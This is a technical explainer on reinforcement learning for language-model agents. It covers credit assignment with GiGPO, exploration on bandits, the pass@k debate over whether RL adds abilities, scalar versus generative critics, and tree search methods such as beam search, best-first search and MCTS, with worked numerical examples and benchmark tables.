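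GiGPO first computes an advantage for each whole attempt, Aᴱ, much as GRPO does. It then searches the finished attempts for states that occur more than once and collects the actions taken from each. For every such action it adds up the later rewards, discounted by γ for each step of delay, and subtracts the average for that state to get a second advantage, Aˢ. The action's total advantage is

A = Aᴱ + ω · Aˢ

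where ω sets the weight of the second comparison. Feng and colleagues set it to 1.

They illustrate the method with two attempts in WebShop that reach the same results page. In one, the agent clicks the second item, finds that it is wrong, goes back, clicks the first item and succeeds. In the other, it clicks "Next Page" and eventually fails. Suppose γ is 0.95 and the purchase comes one step after the right click (these numbers are invented):

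| Action on the results page | Discounted reward | Aˢ, without dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Click the first item | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Click the second item | 0.86 | +0.25 |
| Click "Next Page" | 0 | −0.60 |

The ranking is right, although the wrong click still has a positive advantage because the agent recovered from it. The ranking depends on discounting, because with γ at 1, the usual choice for language models, the right and wrong clicks would score the same.

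Feng and colleagues trained two small Qwen2.5 models with eight attempts per group. The table gives success rates in per cent, and those for the trained models are averages over three training runs.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct prompt, no training | 12.8 | 11.3 | 31.2 | 19.5 |
| PPO with a critic | 54.4 | 51.5 | 80.4 | 68.7 |
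| GRPO | 72.8 | 56.8 | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.1 | 67.4 | 90.2 | 75.2 |

GiGPO beat GRPO by 9 to 13 points, more than the standard deviation of 2 to 5 points between runs. Removing either of its two advantage estimates lowered performance considerably. The extra calculation took about half a second of a 363-second training iteration. Training with either method made a bigger difference than the choice between them. Even the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO beat a prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 60.3% on ALFWorld and 35.9% on WebShop. However, Gemini, unlike the small models, had not been trained on these environments.

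The GiGPO scores in the table come from a version that does not divide by the standard deviation. Dividing gives extra weight to rare outcomes. For example, in a group of eight with one success, GRPO, which does divide, gives that success an advantage of +2.65. Feng and colleagues found that leaving out the division helped on the harder tasks and made little difference on the others.

ALFWorld suits GiGPO well, since more than 65% of its states recurred during training. If no state recurs, GiGPO reduces to GRPO. Its successors have mostly kept the requirement that states match exactly. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the text of web pages, room descriptions and program outputs, and *PGPO* (2026) compares the current observation but not the history that led to it. Two agents may read the same description of a table when one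 is carrying a hot mug and the other a cold one. Comparing their next actions then gives those actions credit for something that happened earlier. Both papers also try looser matching on ALFWorld, which lets identical states match even if they are worded differently, but it doesn't detect differences that are missing from the text.

Most of this evidence, including that in *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026), comes from the same two environments and from models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. It is unclear how much these comparisons would help a large model on less repetitive tasks.

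### What training does to exploration

Prompted models often settle on an option too early. Schmied and colleagues trained the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 on bandit problems, using the models' own written reasoning and the rewards they earned. Training reduced regret, which is the reward an agent loses by not always choosing the best option. The share of options that the smaller model tried fell during the first 10,000 updates but ended 12 percentage points higher than before training.

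Training weakened the smallest model's habit of copying the most frequent action in its history. When the history contained up to ten repetitions, the share of copied actions fell from 70% to 35%, but it stayed high after long runs of repetition. A bonus of 1 point for pressing each untried button had a larger effect on exploration, raising coverage from 50% to 70%. Schmied and colleagues also conclude that training narrows the gap between knowing the right action and taking it. The evidence is less direct, because they measured the original gap in the 27-billion-parameter model but trained the smaller two.

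The training also helped in noughts and crosses, where actions do change later states. The 2-billion-parameter model's average result against an opponent that moved at random rose from 0.15 to 0.75, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Against a strong search program, it went from losing nearly every game to drawing on average.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a less reassuring pattern in *When Greedy Wins*. They trained Qwen2.5 models on bandit problems with five options, called arms, for 50 steps at a time, then tested them for 300 steps. One version learned from the bandit's rewards, and another received a reward of 1 whenever it chose the same arm as the UCB algorithm. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

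| Policy | Best arm chosen, % of steps | Never chose the best arm after step 150, % of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.1 | 0.0 |
| Trained on bandit rewards | 79.8 | 4.7 |
| Trained to match UCB | 85.7 | 9.4 |
| UCB itself | 80.6 | 4.7 |

Both trained models chose the best arm more often, but they sometimes abandoned it for good. The rates of 4.7% and 9.4% correspond to only three and six of the 64 test runs, so they are uncertain. A possible cause appears in the written reasoning of the model trained to match UCB. UCB's bonus for an arm depends on log(t) divided by the number of times the agent has tried that arm, so a neglected arm's bonus keeps growing with the total number of steps t. The model nearly always replaced t with the arm's own count. This kept a neglected arm's bonus fixed, so an arm that looked bad early on was never tried again.

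*When Greedy Wins* attributes this shortcut to the reward. Late in a run, UCB mostly chooses the arm with the best average, so a model can earn most of the imitation reward by choosing that arm without learning when to explore.

The models in the two studies explored by different amounts before training, which may explain why the studies seem to disagree about whether training encourages exploration. The smallest Gemma model tried too few arms. Qwen, which received a summary of each arm's results, chose an arm other than the current favourite in about a third of steps, even after hundreds of tries. In both cases, training probably moved the model towards the amount of exploration that is worthwhile within 50 steps. An agent that must work for longer needs training over longer runs, or an explicit reward for exploring.

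### New abilities or more reliable ones

When a trained policy succeeds more often, it may be solving tasks that it could not solve before, or it may be more reliably solving tasks that it already solved occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate the two by measuring pass@k at large k. They count a problem as already within the ability of the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) if that model solves it once in several hundred attempts.

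In comparisons on mathematics, code and problems with images, models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models on a single attempt, but the base models caught up at tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead with 128 attempts per problem. In a separate training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

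In a hypothetical example, training raises a base model's success rate on problem A from 30% to 90% but lowers its rate on problem B from 2% to 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 0.16 to 0.45, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 1 to 0.61 because the model now rarely solves B.

Lucky guesses could inflate a base model's score over many attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the hardest problems. The base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 grade-school problems that it rarely solved. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though this test used only two competition problems. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, raised pass@k across the whole range of k. They concluded that current reinforcement learning made existing abilities more reliable without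 adding new ones, and suggested that interaction over several turns might change this.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept the decline but dispute the conclusion. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated success rate is 1/8, which already puts its pass@256 at almost 1. Further training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it can make the policy's solutions less varied, which hurts performance on other problems. Nearly all standard training is on such problems. When they tracked problems that the base model had failed 256 times, some became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems became unsolvable. Failing 256 times does not prove that a model lacks an ability, since a model with a 0.2% success rate on a problem would fail all 256 attempts 60% of the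 time.

Their stronger evidence comes from training only on problems with no success in eight attempts, which raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all fail, so they gave failures a reward of −1, which shifts probability from the sampled wrong answers to other answers. They then built a method, Bayesian boundary gating, that concentrates on these problems and gives successes less weight.

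| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5 | 96.2 | 7.4 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 77.5 | 93.0 | 10.8 | 46.7 |
| Boundary gating | 75.6 | 96.6 | 9.9 | 63.3 |

The improvement over the base model on AIME 2025 amounts to three of the competition's 30 problems. A simpler remedy is to stop training earlier. On two other benchmarks, continuing training from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the data raised average pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

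Later results show that the decline is common but not inevitable. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, reports that first-attempt accuracy rose by about two points while the share of problems solved within 64 attempts fell by about three. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) found that both measures rose in a 1-billion-parameter model, with pass@256 going from 94.5% to 96.9%. They still side with Yue and colleagues, partly because the model's internal representation of reasoning errors did not become clearer. Where coverage falls, the loss matters most to anyone who plans to sample many attempts or search among them. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that sampling and search are most useful on problems that a model rarely solves.

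In tasks with many steps, ability is harder to distinguish from reliability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) bases its explanation on how errors compound over a chain of steps. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 70% of the time completes the chain 0.08% of the time, and its pass@256 is 0.18. If training raises its accuracy per step to 90%, it completes the chain 12% of the time and its pass@256 is almost 1. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it now solves a task it would probably have failed in all 256 attempts before training.

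Experiments with agents fit this account. Zhai and Shao (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, varied both the number of attempts and the number of turns allowed in each. On tasks that required a sequence of searches, each building on the last, the trained agent's lead over the base model grew as k increased. On simpler tasks, they found the same pattern as Yue and colleagues. Fine-tuning on matched examples reduced what the agent could do on the sequential tasks, so exposure to the data does not explain the gain. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) also found that the trained agent stayed ahead as k grew.

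The base model still limits what training can achieve. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on physics problems in which a change of conditions makes a familiar formula wrong. The model learned all 10 problem types that it had originally answered correctly more than 10% of the time, but only 6 of the 32 that it had answered correctly less than 0.5% of the time. This is roughly what we would expect from group comparison, because at a success rate of 0.5%, about 96% of groups of eight answers contain no success to learn from.

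Partial credit can make training work when the model rarely produces a complete solution. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a small model initially produced a target solution about 0.5% of the time. Training with a reward only for the complete solution failed, but rewarding correct progress along the way raised the rate to nearly 50%. This approach requires a way to recognise progress, and it may not help when the model lacks a necessary skill altogether. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practising basic skills transferred only weakly to tasks that needed an operation the model had not practised.

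Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the dispute has no general answer because the outcome depends on what the base model can already do. Qu distinguishes models that sometimes produce a full solution, models that can perform each part but rarely combine them, and models that lack some of the parts. This idea accounts for most of the conflicting results, though so far Qu has tested it only on artificial tasks with three small models. It also suggests a low-compute check before training, which is to sample the base model many times on the target task and, if it never succeeds, test the parts separately. Ordinary outcome rewards are a reasonable choice if full solutions appear, and partial credit is reasonable if only the parts do. If some parts are missing, it is better to start with examples from a stronger model.

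## Estimating the chance of success from a partial attempt

GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same score. The value of a state is here the policy's chance of success from that state, so estimating it at each state would show where in the attempt the chance rose or fell. The table lists four ways to estimate this value.

| Method | Cost | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a prompted model for a score | One call per state, no training | Too little information about the policy that will continue |
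| Average the results of K rollouts | K continuations to the end of the task, per state | Chance, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√K |
| Train a scalar critic, which outputs one number | Training a second model, then one pass for all states | Predictions that change too little within an attempt |
| Train a critic that reasons before it gives a number | More training, then a few hundred tokens per state | The same kinds of error, but smaller in tests so far |

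### Asking a model for a score

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure* (2026), the agent writes a confidence from 0 to 100 alongside each action. This number should match the value of the state, not the chance that the current step is correct. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that accurate confidence in single steps gives limited information about the whole attempt. For example, suppose an attempt has ten steps, each with a 95% chance of being correct, and any error makes it fail. The attempt succeeds about 60% of the time if errors are independent, but 95% of the time if the errors at every step fall in the same 5% of attempts.

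Prompted scores are also weakest early in an attempt, when a warning would save the most work. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tracked several measures of uncertainty in agents that search for information over many steps. Early measurements did not predict failure. The agents' stated confidence became much more informative only after their last change of search direction.

Using a stronger model does not solve the problem. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 partial maths solutions written by Qwen3-8B-Base, a small open model, and asked how likely the small model was to succeed. The mean squared error, which is the average squared gap between GPT-5's prediction and the small model's chance of success, was 0.164. It fell to 0.129 when the prompt also gave the small model's size and average success rate, and asked GPT-5 to infer the small model's ability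 from the text. GPT-5 can presumably spot a wrong line, but it cannot easily tell whether this small model will recover from it.

### Averaging rollouts

Rollouts avoid that difficulty because the policy itself does the continuing. With K rollouts from state s, the estimate is their average reward:

V̂(s) = (1/K) · Σₖ Rₖ

The average is unbiased, meaning that it is neither too high nor too low in expectation. If the true value is v, its standard error is

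√( v(1 − v) / K )

When the true chance of success v is 0.5, the standard error of its estimate is 0.18 with 8 rollouts and 0.06 with 64. The error is smaller when v is near 0 or 1, because the outcome is nearly certain. It is larger for a change in value, because the estimates before and after a step both contain noise. At v = 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 0.25 with 8 rollouts per state and 0.09 with 64. Eight rollouts per state are therefore rarely enough to detect a step that raises the chance of success from 0.45 to 0.55.

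The computation required rises quickly with the length of the task. In the earlier software example, with 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt, running eight rollouts from every turn to assign credit within one attempt would generate about 34 million tokens, or about as much text as 256 full attempts. The environment must also let the program return to each state.

Mathematics meets that condition, and Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, used it to remove the critic from PPO. Their method splits each solution into reasoning steps, samples nine rollouts from each intermediate state, and scores a step by the change in estimated value:

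Â(sₜ, aₜ) = V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

Every token in the step gets this advantage. The extra rollouts serve only to estimate values, and the policy does not learn from them directly.

VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO and GRPO on two sets of maths problems, with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. Each iteration took up to five times as long as PPO's for the smaller model and twice as long for the larger one. But VinePPO needed far fewer iterations, so it matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time for the smaller model and two-thirds for the larger. These models are small and their solutions short by current standards. For responses averaging 2,048 tokens, Shan and colleagues calculate that even four rollouts per segment would make each iteration take 4.3 times as much computation as PPO's.

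Kazemnejad and colleagues also checked PPO's critic against averages of 256 rollouts. The critic explained 70% to 90% of the variance in returns, which is good by a common measure. But when they sampled five possible next steps from the same state, the critic rated the best one highest only slightly more often than chance for most of training. It also became less accurate later in a solution, while the rollout estimates became more accurate.

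### How a scalar critic learns, and what it misses

A scalar critic makes a prediction at every token, and after each attempt, training moves all these predictions towards the final reward R. A single result of 0 or 1 is a crude label for a probability, but it works on average. If the prediction is V̂ and the true value is v, the expected squared error is

E[ (V̂ − R)² ] = (V̂ − v)² + v(1 − v)

The term v(1 − v) is the variance of the outcome and does not depend on V̂, so the error is smallest when V̂ equals v.

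The critic has to learn from unfinished attempts as well as finished ones. Some training programs discard attempts that run out of tokens. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) found in *EasyPPO* that discarding them for both the policy and the critic lets the number of unfinished attempts grow, because training then maximises reward only among attempts that finish. If 60% of attempts run out of tokens and half of the rest succeed, the average reward among finished attempts is 0.5, but the chance of success is 0.2. They instead discard unfinished attempts when updating the policy but keep them when training the critic.

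Even a critic trained on every attempt can miss changes in the chance of success within a single attempt. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this value flattening in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*. They estimated the value at 19 points in each of 64 maths solutions, using 128 to 256 rollouts per point. The rollout estimates often changed sharply between neighbouring points, while the critic's predictions barely moved and sometimes moved in the wrong direction. As training went on, the critic became better at telling successful attempts from failed ones, but its predictions varied less within each attempt. This would explain how a critic can account for most of the variance in returns and still rank next steps poorly.

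Li and colleagues trace part of the problem to the labels. Every state in an attempt has the same label R, so the critic's loss over T states splits into two parts:

(1/T) · Σₜ (Vₜ − R)² = (V̄ − R)² + (1/T) · Σₜ (Vₜ − V̄)²

Here V̄ is the critic's average prediction over the attempt. The last part is the variance of the predictions, so the loss penalises any change in them. In the mug example, the true values are 0.31 before heating and 0.8 after. If the attempt succeeds, a critic that predicts these values exactly has a loss of 0.26, while one that predicts their average, 0.555, at both points has a loss of 0.20. If the attempt fails, the second critic's loss is also lower by 0.06.

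Flat predictions still aren't optimal overall, because other attempts start from the same state and put the mug down cold, and no flat prediction fits both kinds of attempt. With unlimited data, the true values would still give the lowest loss. In long texts, however, two attempts rarely share a state after the first few tokens, so the critic has little direct evidence against flat predictions. Li and colleagues found that neighbouring states, which differ by only one token, produce nearly identical updates, and they give this as another cause of flatness.

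To fix this, they train the critic at only three points in each attempt, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, and add a fourth at 95% for very long responses. The table gives average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, critic trained at every token | 37.6 | 48.5 |
| GRPO | 39.3 | 47.9 |
| PPO, critic trained at a few points | 45.6 | 50.5 |

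The critic's predictions also moved closer to the rollout values. But one control does not fit the explanation well. Training at three random points scored 36.6% on the smaller model, slightly worse than training at every token, even though random points also reduce the variance penalty and seldom fall close together in a response of thousands of tokens. Covering the ending may matter more, since removing the extra late point raised the rate of repetitive output from 1% to 18%. The remedy seems to work at these sizes, but the loss formula may not fully explain why.

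### Critics that reason before they give a number

Shan and colleagues instead attribute the problem to scalar critics doing too little computation. They trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the values of one fixed policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, and repeated the training ten times at each size. The error was about the same at every size but varied sharply between repetitions.

Their alternative, Generative Actor-Critic, keeps the language model's ability to generate text. It divides a solution into segments of about 120 tokens. At each boundary, the critic reads the problem, the partial solution and a description of the policy, writes about 300 tokens of reasoning, and gives a whole number from 0 to 10, which the program divides by 10. The critic first learns to imitate reasoning written by GPT-5, then trains by reinforcement learning with the reward 1 − (R − V̂)², which is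 highest on average when its prediction V̂ equals the true value. The critic and policy then train together.

| Source of the estimate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, prompted | 0.299 |
| The same model after imitating GPT-5's reasoning | 0.137 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 0.129 |
| The 8B critic after reinforcement learning on outcomes | 0.051 |

An error of 0.051 is about what averaging five rollouts would give at v = 0.5. The critic's real error is somewhat smaller, because each reference value came from only 16 rollouts and is itself noisy. Generative critics had lower errors than scalar critics at every model size, and their errors fell as model size increased.

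But most of the improvement over GPT-5 comes from training on the policy's own results, and a scalar critic is trained on these too. In a direct comparison on the same kind of problem, the scalar critic's error was 0.067 and the generative critic's was 0.053. The gap was wider on unfamiliar material, with errors of 0.058 and 0.030 respectively on graduate-level science questions.

Shan and colleagues also tested whether the critics could rank steps. Given eight candidate next segments, the generative critic ranked the best one first 33% of the time, compared with 20% for the scalar critic and 12.5% for a random choice. This measure gives no credit for choosing a close second, and the reference ranking was estimated from 32 rollouts per candidate, so even a perfect critic would score below 100%.

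The gains in the trained policy were modest. The table shows average accuracy on six maths benchmarks after 200 steps of training.

| Method | Main run, % | Mean of three runs, % | Cost per iteration, PPO = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.2 | 50.0 | 0.6 |
| PPO with a scalar critic | 50.4 | 50.9 | 1.0 |
| PPO with a generative critic | 51.9 | one run only | 2.1 |

The single generative run beat the best of the three scalar runs, which reached 51.2%, by only 0.7 points. Nearly all of the generative run's lead over GRPO came from two small competition sets, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, and it trailed GRPO by a point on AIME 2025. It also used about 4.5 times as much computation as GRPO, including the critic's preparatory training. The methods had the same number of steps, not the same amount of computation, so the experiment doesn't show that a generative critic is the best use of a fixed computing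 budget.

### How far the complexity argument reaches

Predicting whether half a proof will succeed may require working out the other half, and a scalar critic has to do this in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Theorists have shown that in one pass, a transformer of fixed depth and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of constant depth can solve. Finding values can be much harder than that. Feng and Zhong, whose theory Shan and colleagues use, constructed decision processes in which finding values is P-complete, meaning as hard as any problem a computer can solve in polynomial time.

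Most theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. If they are right, no scalar critic of fixed depth can represent the values in all of these processes, however wide it is. A model that writes out its reasoning avoids this limit because each token it writes becomes input to another pass. With a polynomial number of tokens, it can solve any problem in P.

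This theoretical result concerns the worst case, in processes built to be hard. Ordinary maths solutions may not contain such cases, and a scalar critic could still be nearly right in almost all cases. A larger scalar critic could also still do better than a smaller one on real data. The theoretical guarantee needs reasoning that can grow with the problem, but the generative critic's reasoning is limited to 1,024 tokens. The theory gives a reason to try a critic that reasons, but it doesn't establish why the scalar critics stopped improving.

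Faulty training is a competing explanation. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, trained a small model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve, where a sound method should reach almost perfect reward. Ordinary PPO collapsed. They changed PPO's clipping rule and then found that an unbounded scalar critic predicted values outside the possible range of 0 to 1. Learning became stable when they forced the critic's output into that range and trained it on real outcomes rather than partly on its own earlier predictions.

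Their full recipe samples one response per problem. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, it beat a method that compares 16 responses per problem, and it roughly matched that method on the base version. Both methods used the same total number of attempts, but the comparison leaves out the computing resources the critic uses.

These results raise a doubt about Shan and colleagues' comparison of scalar and generative critics. They describe the standard scalar critic as having a plain linear output, which has no bounds, while the generative critic's score is limited to between 0 and 10. Part of the generative critic's advantage may therefore come from the bound and not from the reasoning. The results don't directly refute Shan and colleagues, because they don't show that scalar critics become more accurate with size.

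### A poor baseline adds noise, but a poor reward changes the goal

With critics this inaccurate, it may seem odd that PPO works at all. The explanation lies in how training uses the critic. In the simplest version the advantage is R − V(s), and V(s) serves as a baseline, a number that training subtracts from the reward. On average, any baseline b(s) that does not depend on the action leaves the policy gradient unchanged:

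Σₐ π(a | s) · b(s) · ∇ log π(a | s) = b(s) · ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = b(s) · ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all actions always add up to 1, so pushing them all up by the same amount has no overall effect.

The mug example, with its 0.3 probability of heating first and success rates of 0.8 and 0.1, shows this in numbers. If a single parameter, the log-odds of heating, controls the choice, the average update is

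0.3 × 0.7 × [ (0.8 − b) − (0.1 − b) ] = 0.147

The baseline b cancels from the average update but affects how much individual updates vary. Their standard deviation is 0.21 when b equals the true value (b = 0.31) and 0.32 when a bad critic predicts 0 (b = 0). With the bad critic, it therefore takes about 2.2 times as many attempts to reach the same precision.

An error in the reward does not cancel out. Suppose a flawed reward model gives an average score of 0.9 to attempts in which the agent puts the mug down cold, and a correct 0.8 to the others. The average update becomes 0.21 × (0.8 − 0.9) = −0.021, so training makes the agent less likely to heat the mug, and more attempts make this result more certain.

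For the same reason, the critic can see information hidden from the policy, as long as that information does not depend on the current action. In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) gave critics the correct answer or the other attempts in the group. This improved the trained policy in all four experiments with a 4-billion-parameter model. The improvement was largest in sudoku, where a critic without the solution has to solve much of the puzzle to estimate the value of a move.

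Training is less protected from the critic's errors when it uses the critic as more than a baseline. PPO often bootstraps, which means it replaces part of the real outcome with the critic's prediction for a later state. This reduces noise, but the later state depends on the action, so the critic's errors no longer cancel. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 controls the mixture. At λ = 1 the advantage is R − V(s), so a critic that predicts the same value for every state gives every token the same advantage, much as GRPO does. At λ = 0, with no reward before the end, the advantage of every action but the last is V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), so the critic in effect acts as a reward model. VinePPO can use the same difference safely because its rollout estimates of V are unbiased.

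Small changes in λ matter in long responses. For the first of 8,192 tokens, the final reward's weight in the advantage is about λ⁸¹⁹², which is 0.4 for λ = 0.999888 and practically zero for λ = 0.99. Venkatraman and colleagues got better results with 0.999888 than with 1, so a little bias can be justified if it reduces noise. Qi and colleagues found that 0.99 destabilised training until they repaired the critic.

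Since a critic mainly reduces noise, it should help most when there are few attempts to average over. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu et al., 2026) tested this in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. On maths problems, the best version of PPO scored 1.9 to 2.7 points higher than GRPO with 4 or 16 attempts per update, but GRPO matched or beat it at 1,024. For agents in a computer terminal, PPO scored up to 5.9 points higher at 128 and 512 attempts, and the two methods tied at 2,048.

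In the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512 while using about a quarter of the computation (91 GPU-hours versus 342). At 2,048 attempts per update, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computation. The terminal results come from one training run per setting, and the critics could see the hidden tests, so a critic without that access may help less. Wei and colleagues also found that GRPO generally needed larger batches to catch up on longer tasks, which makes a critic most attractive when attempts are long and require a lot of computation.

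## How search uses a policy and a value function together

In the mug example, comparing the values of the two next states raised the agent's success from 10% to 80%. Search makes such comparisons over many steps. The policy proposes actions, the value function rates the states they lead to, and an algorithm decides which state to continue from. Search runs while the agent is solving the task and doesn't change the model's weights.

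The partial attempts form a tree whose nodes are states and whose branches are actions. Search algorithms differ mainly in which node they extend next.

### Beam search

Beam search keeps a fixed number b of partial attempts, all equally long. At each step:

1. The policy proposes k next actions for each of the b attempts.
2. The value function scores the b × k resulting states.
3. The algorithm keeps the b best and permanently discards the others.

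With b = 1, the agent always moves to the best-rated next state. A larger b protects against misjudgements, as long as the right state is still among the b best-rated.

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu et al., 2023) applied this method to the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). Each action is one equation, so a game takes three steps. GPT-4 proposed the equations and, under a second prompt, rated the chance of reaching 24 from the remaining numbers as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". On 100 fairly hard games, GPT-4 solved 4% when it wrote its reasoning straight through, 45% with b = 1 and 74% with b = 5.

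The Game of 24 suits search well because many attempts fail early, and the failure is often easy to spot from the remaining numbers. About 60% of chain-of-thought attempts had already failed after the first equation. For crosswords, Yao and colleagues instead used depth-first search, which follows the most promising path until the evaluator rates the current state as unsolvable, then goes back one state and tries another branch.

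### Best-first search on websites

Best-first search keeps all the unexplored states in one list, called the frontier, and extends the state with the highest score, whatever its depth. If a path turns out badly, the search can return to an alternative from several steps earlier.

Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, ran best-first search inside working websites. Their main benchmark, VisualWebArena, has 910 tasks on copies of a classified-ads site, a shop and Reddit. The policy was GPT-4o, which received a screenshot with every clickable element numbered. The search works as follows:

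1. Take the highest-scoring state off the frontier and navigate to it.
2. Score it with the value function, and remember it if it is the best so far.
3. Stop if the score passes a threshold or the search has used its budget of 20 states.
4. Otherwise, if the state is within the depth limit of five, sample 20 suggestions from the policy and keep the five most frequent actions.
5. Execute each of the five and add the resulting pages to the frontier.

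The value function is also GPT-4o, prompted with the task, the screenshots and the earlier actions. It rates the task as complete (1), incomplete but on track (0.5) or failing (0), and the program averages 20 ratings. New pages enter the frontier with their parent's score, because visiting each one to rate it immediately would require more backtracking. When the search stops, the agent goes to the best state it found.

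Search raised success on VisualWebArena from 18.9% to 26.4%, with both agents limited to five actions. The agent without search reached only 19.8% when allowed 30 actions, so the five-action limit does not explain its low score. The largest relative gain, from 12.7% to 22.2%, came on tasks that take a person four to nine actions. On WebArena, a related benchmark that does not require the agent to interpret images, success rose from 15.0% to 19.2%. With the weaker Llama-3-70B as the policy, search more than doubled success on VisualWebArena, from 7.6% to 16.7%. GPT-4o still seems to have supplied the values in that test, so some of the gain may come from the stronger model's value estimates.

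Further tests on 200 of the tasks show how much depended on the value function.

| Set-up | Success, % |
|---|---|
| No search | 24.5 |
| Budget of 5 states | 32.0 |
| Budget of 20 states | 37.0 |
| Budget of 20, one GPT-4o rating per state instead of 20 | 28.5 |
| Budget of 20, ratings from LLaVA, a 34-billion-parameter open model | 30.0 |
| Budget of 20, true success check instead of ratings | 43.5 |

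Using one noisy rating instead of 20 removed about two-thirds of the benefit of search. Even the true success check is an imperfect guide, because it gives 0 to every unfinished state, however promising. An accurate value function might therefore guide search better than the true success check does.

Search takes longer, since a budget of 20 can require up to 20 times as many model calls. The same value function can also be used to choose among complete attempts, but that approach levelled off at about 30%.

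### Monte Carlo tree search

Best-first search scores each state once, so if a good state gets a low score, the search may never return to it. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) revises its estimates during the search and also tries some actions it has explored less. MCTS comes from board-game programs. AlphaGo combined it with neural networks and in 2015 became the first program to beat a professional Go player on a full board without a handicap.

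Each round has four phases:

1. **Selection.** Start at the root and choose an action at each node, using the rule below, until the search reaches a leaf, which is a node it has not yet extended.
2. **Expansion.** Ask the policy for possible actions from the leaf and add them to the tree.
3. **Evaluation.** Estimate the leaf's value, either with a rollout or with a value function.
4. **Backup.** Return this value along the path to the root. For every action on the path, add one to its visit count and update its average value.

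After a set number of rounds, the agent usually takes the most visited action at the root. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives 16 to 128 rollouts as typical for mathematics and 20 to 50 for agents.

Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, use the selection rule of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor. In state s, it picks the action a with the largest

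Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √( Σ_b N(s, b) ) / ( 1 + N(s, a) )

- Q(s, a) is the average value that the search has found so far after taking a in s.
- P(s, a) is the probability that the policy gives to a, called the prior.
- N(s, a) is the number of times the search has taken a from s.
- Σ_b N(s, b) is the total number of such visits over all actions b available in s.
- c sets how much weight exploration gets. In Feng and colleagues' version, it grows slowly with the number of visits.

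The first term favours actions that have done well. The second favours actions that the policy considers likely but the search has seldom tried.

Suppose c is 1, and the search has tried putting the mug down cold three times and heating it once. The total number of visits is 4, and its square root is 2.

| Action | Prior P | Visits N | Exploration term | Score if Q is accurate | Score if Q is wrong |
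|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the mug down cold | 0.7 | 3 | 0.7 × 2 / 4 = 0.35 | 0.1 + 0.35 = 0.45 | 0.6 + 0.35 = 0.95 |
| Heat the mug first | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 × 2 / 2 = 0.30 | 0.8 + 0.30 = 1.10 | 0.3 + 0.30 = 0.60 |

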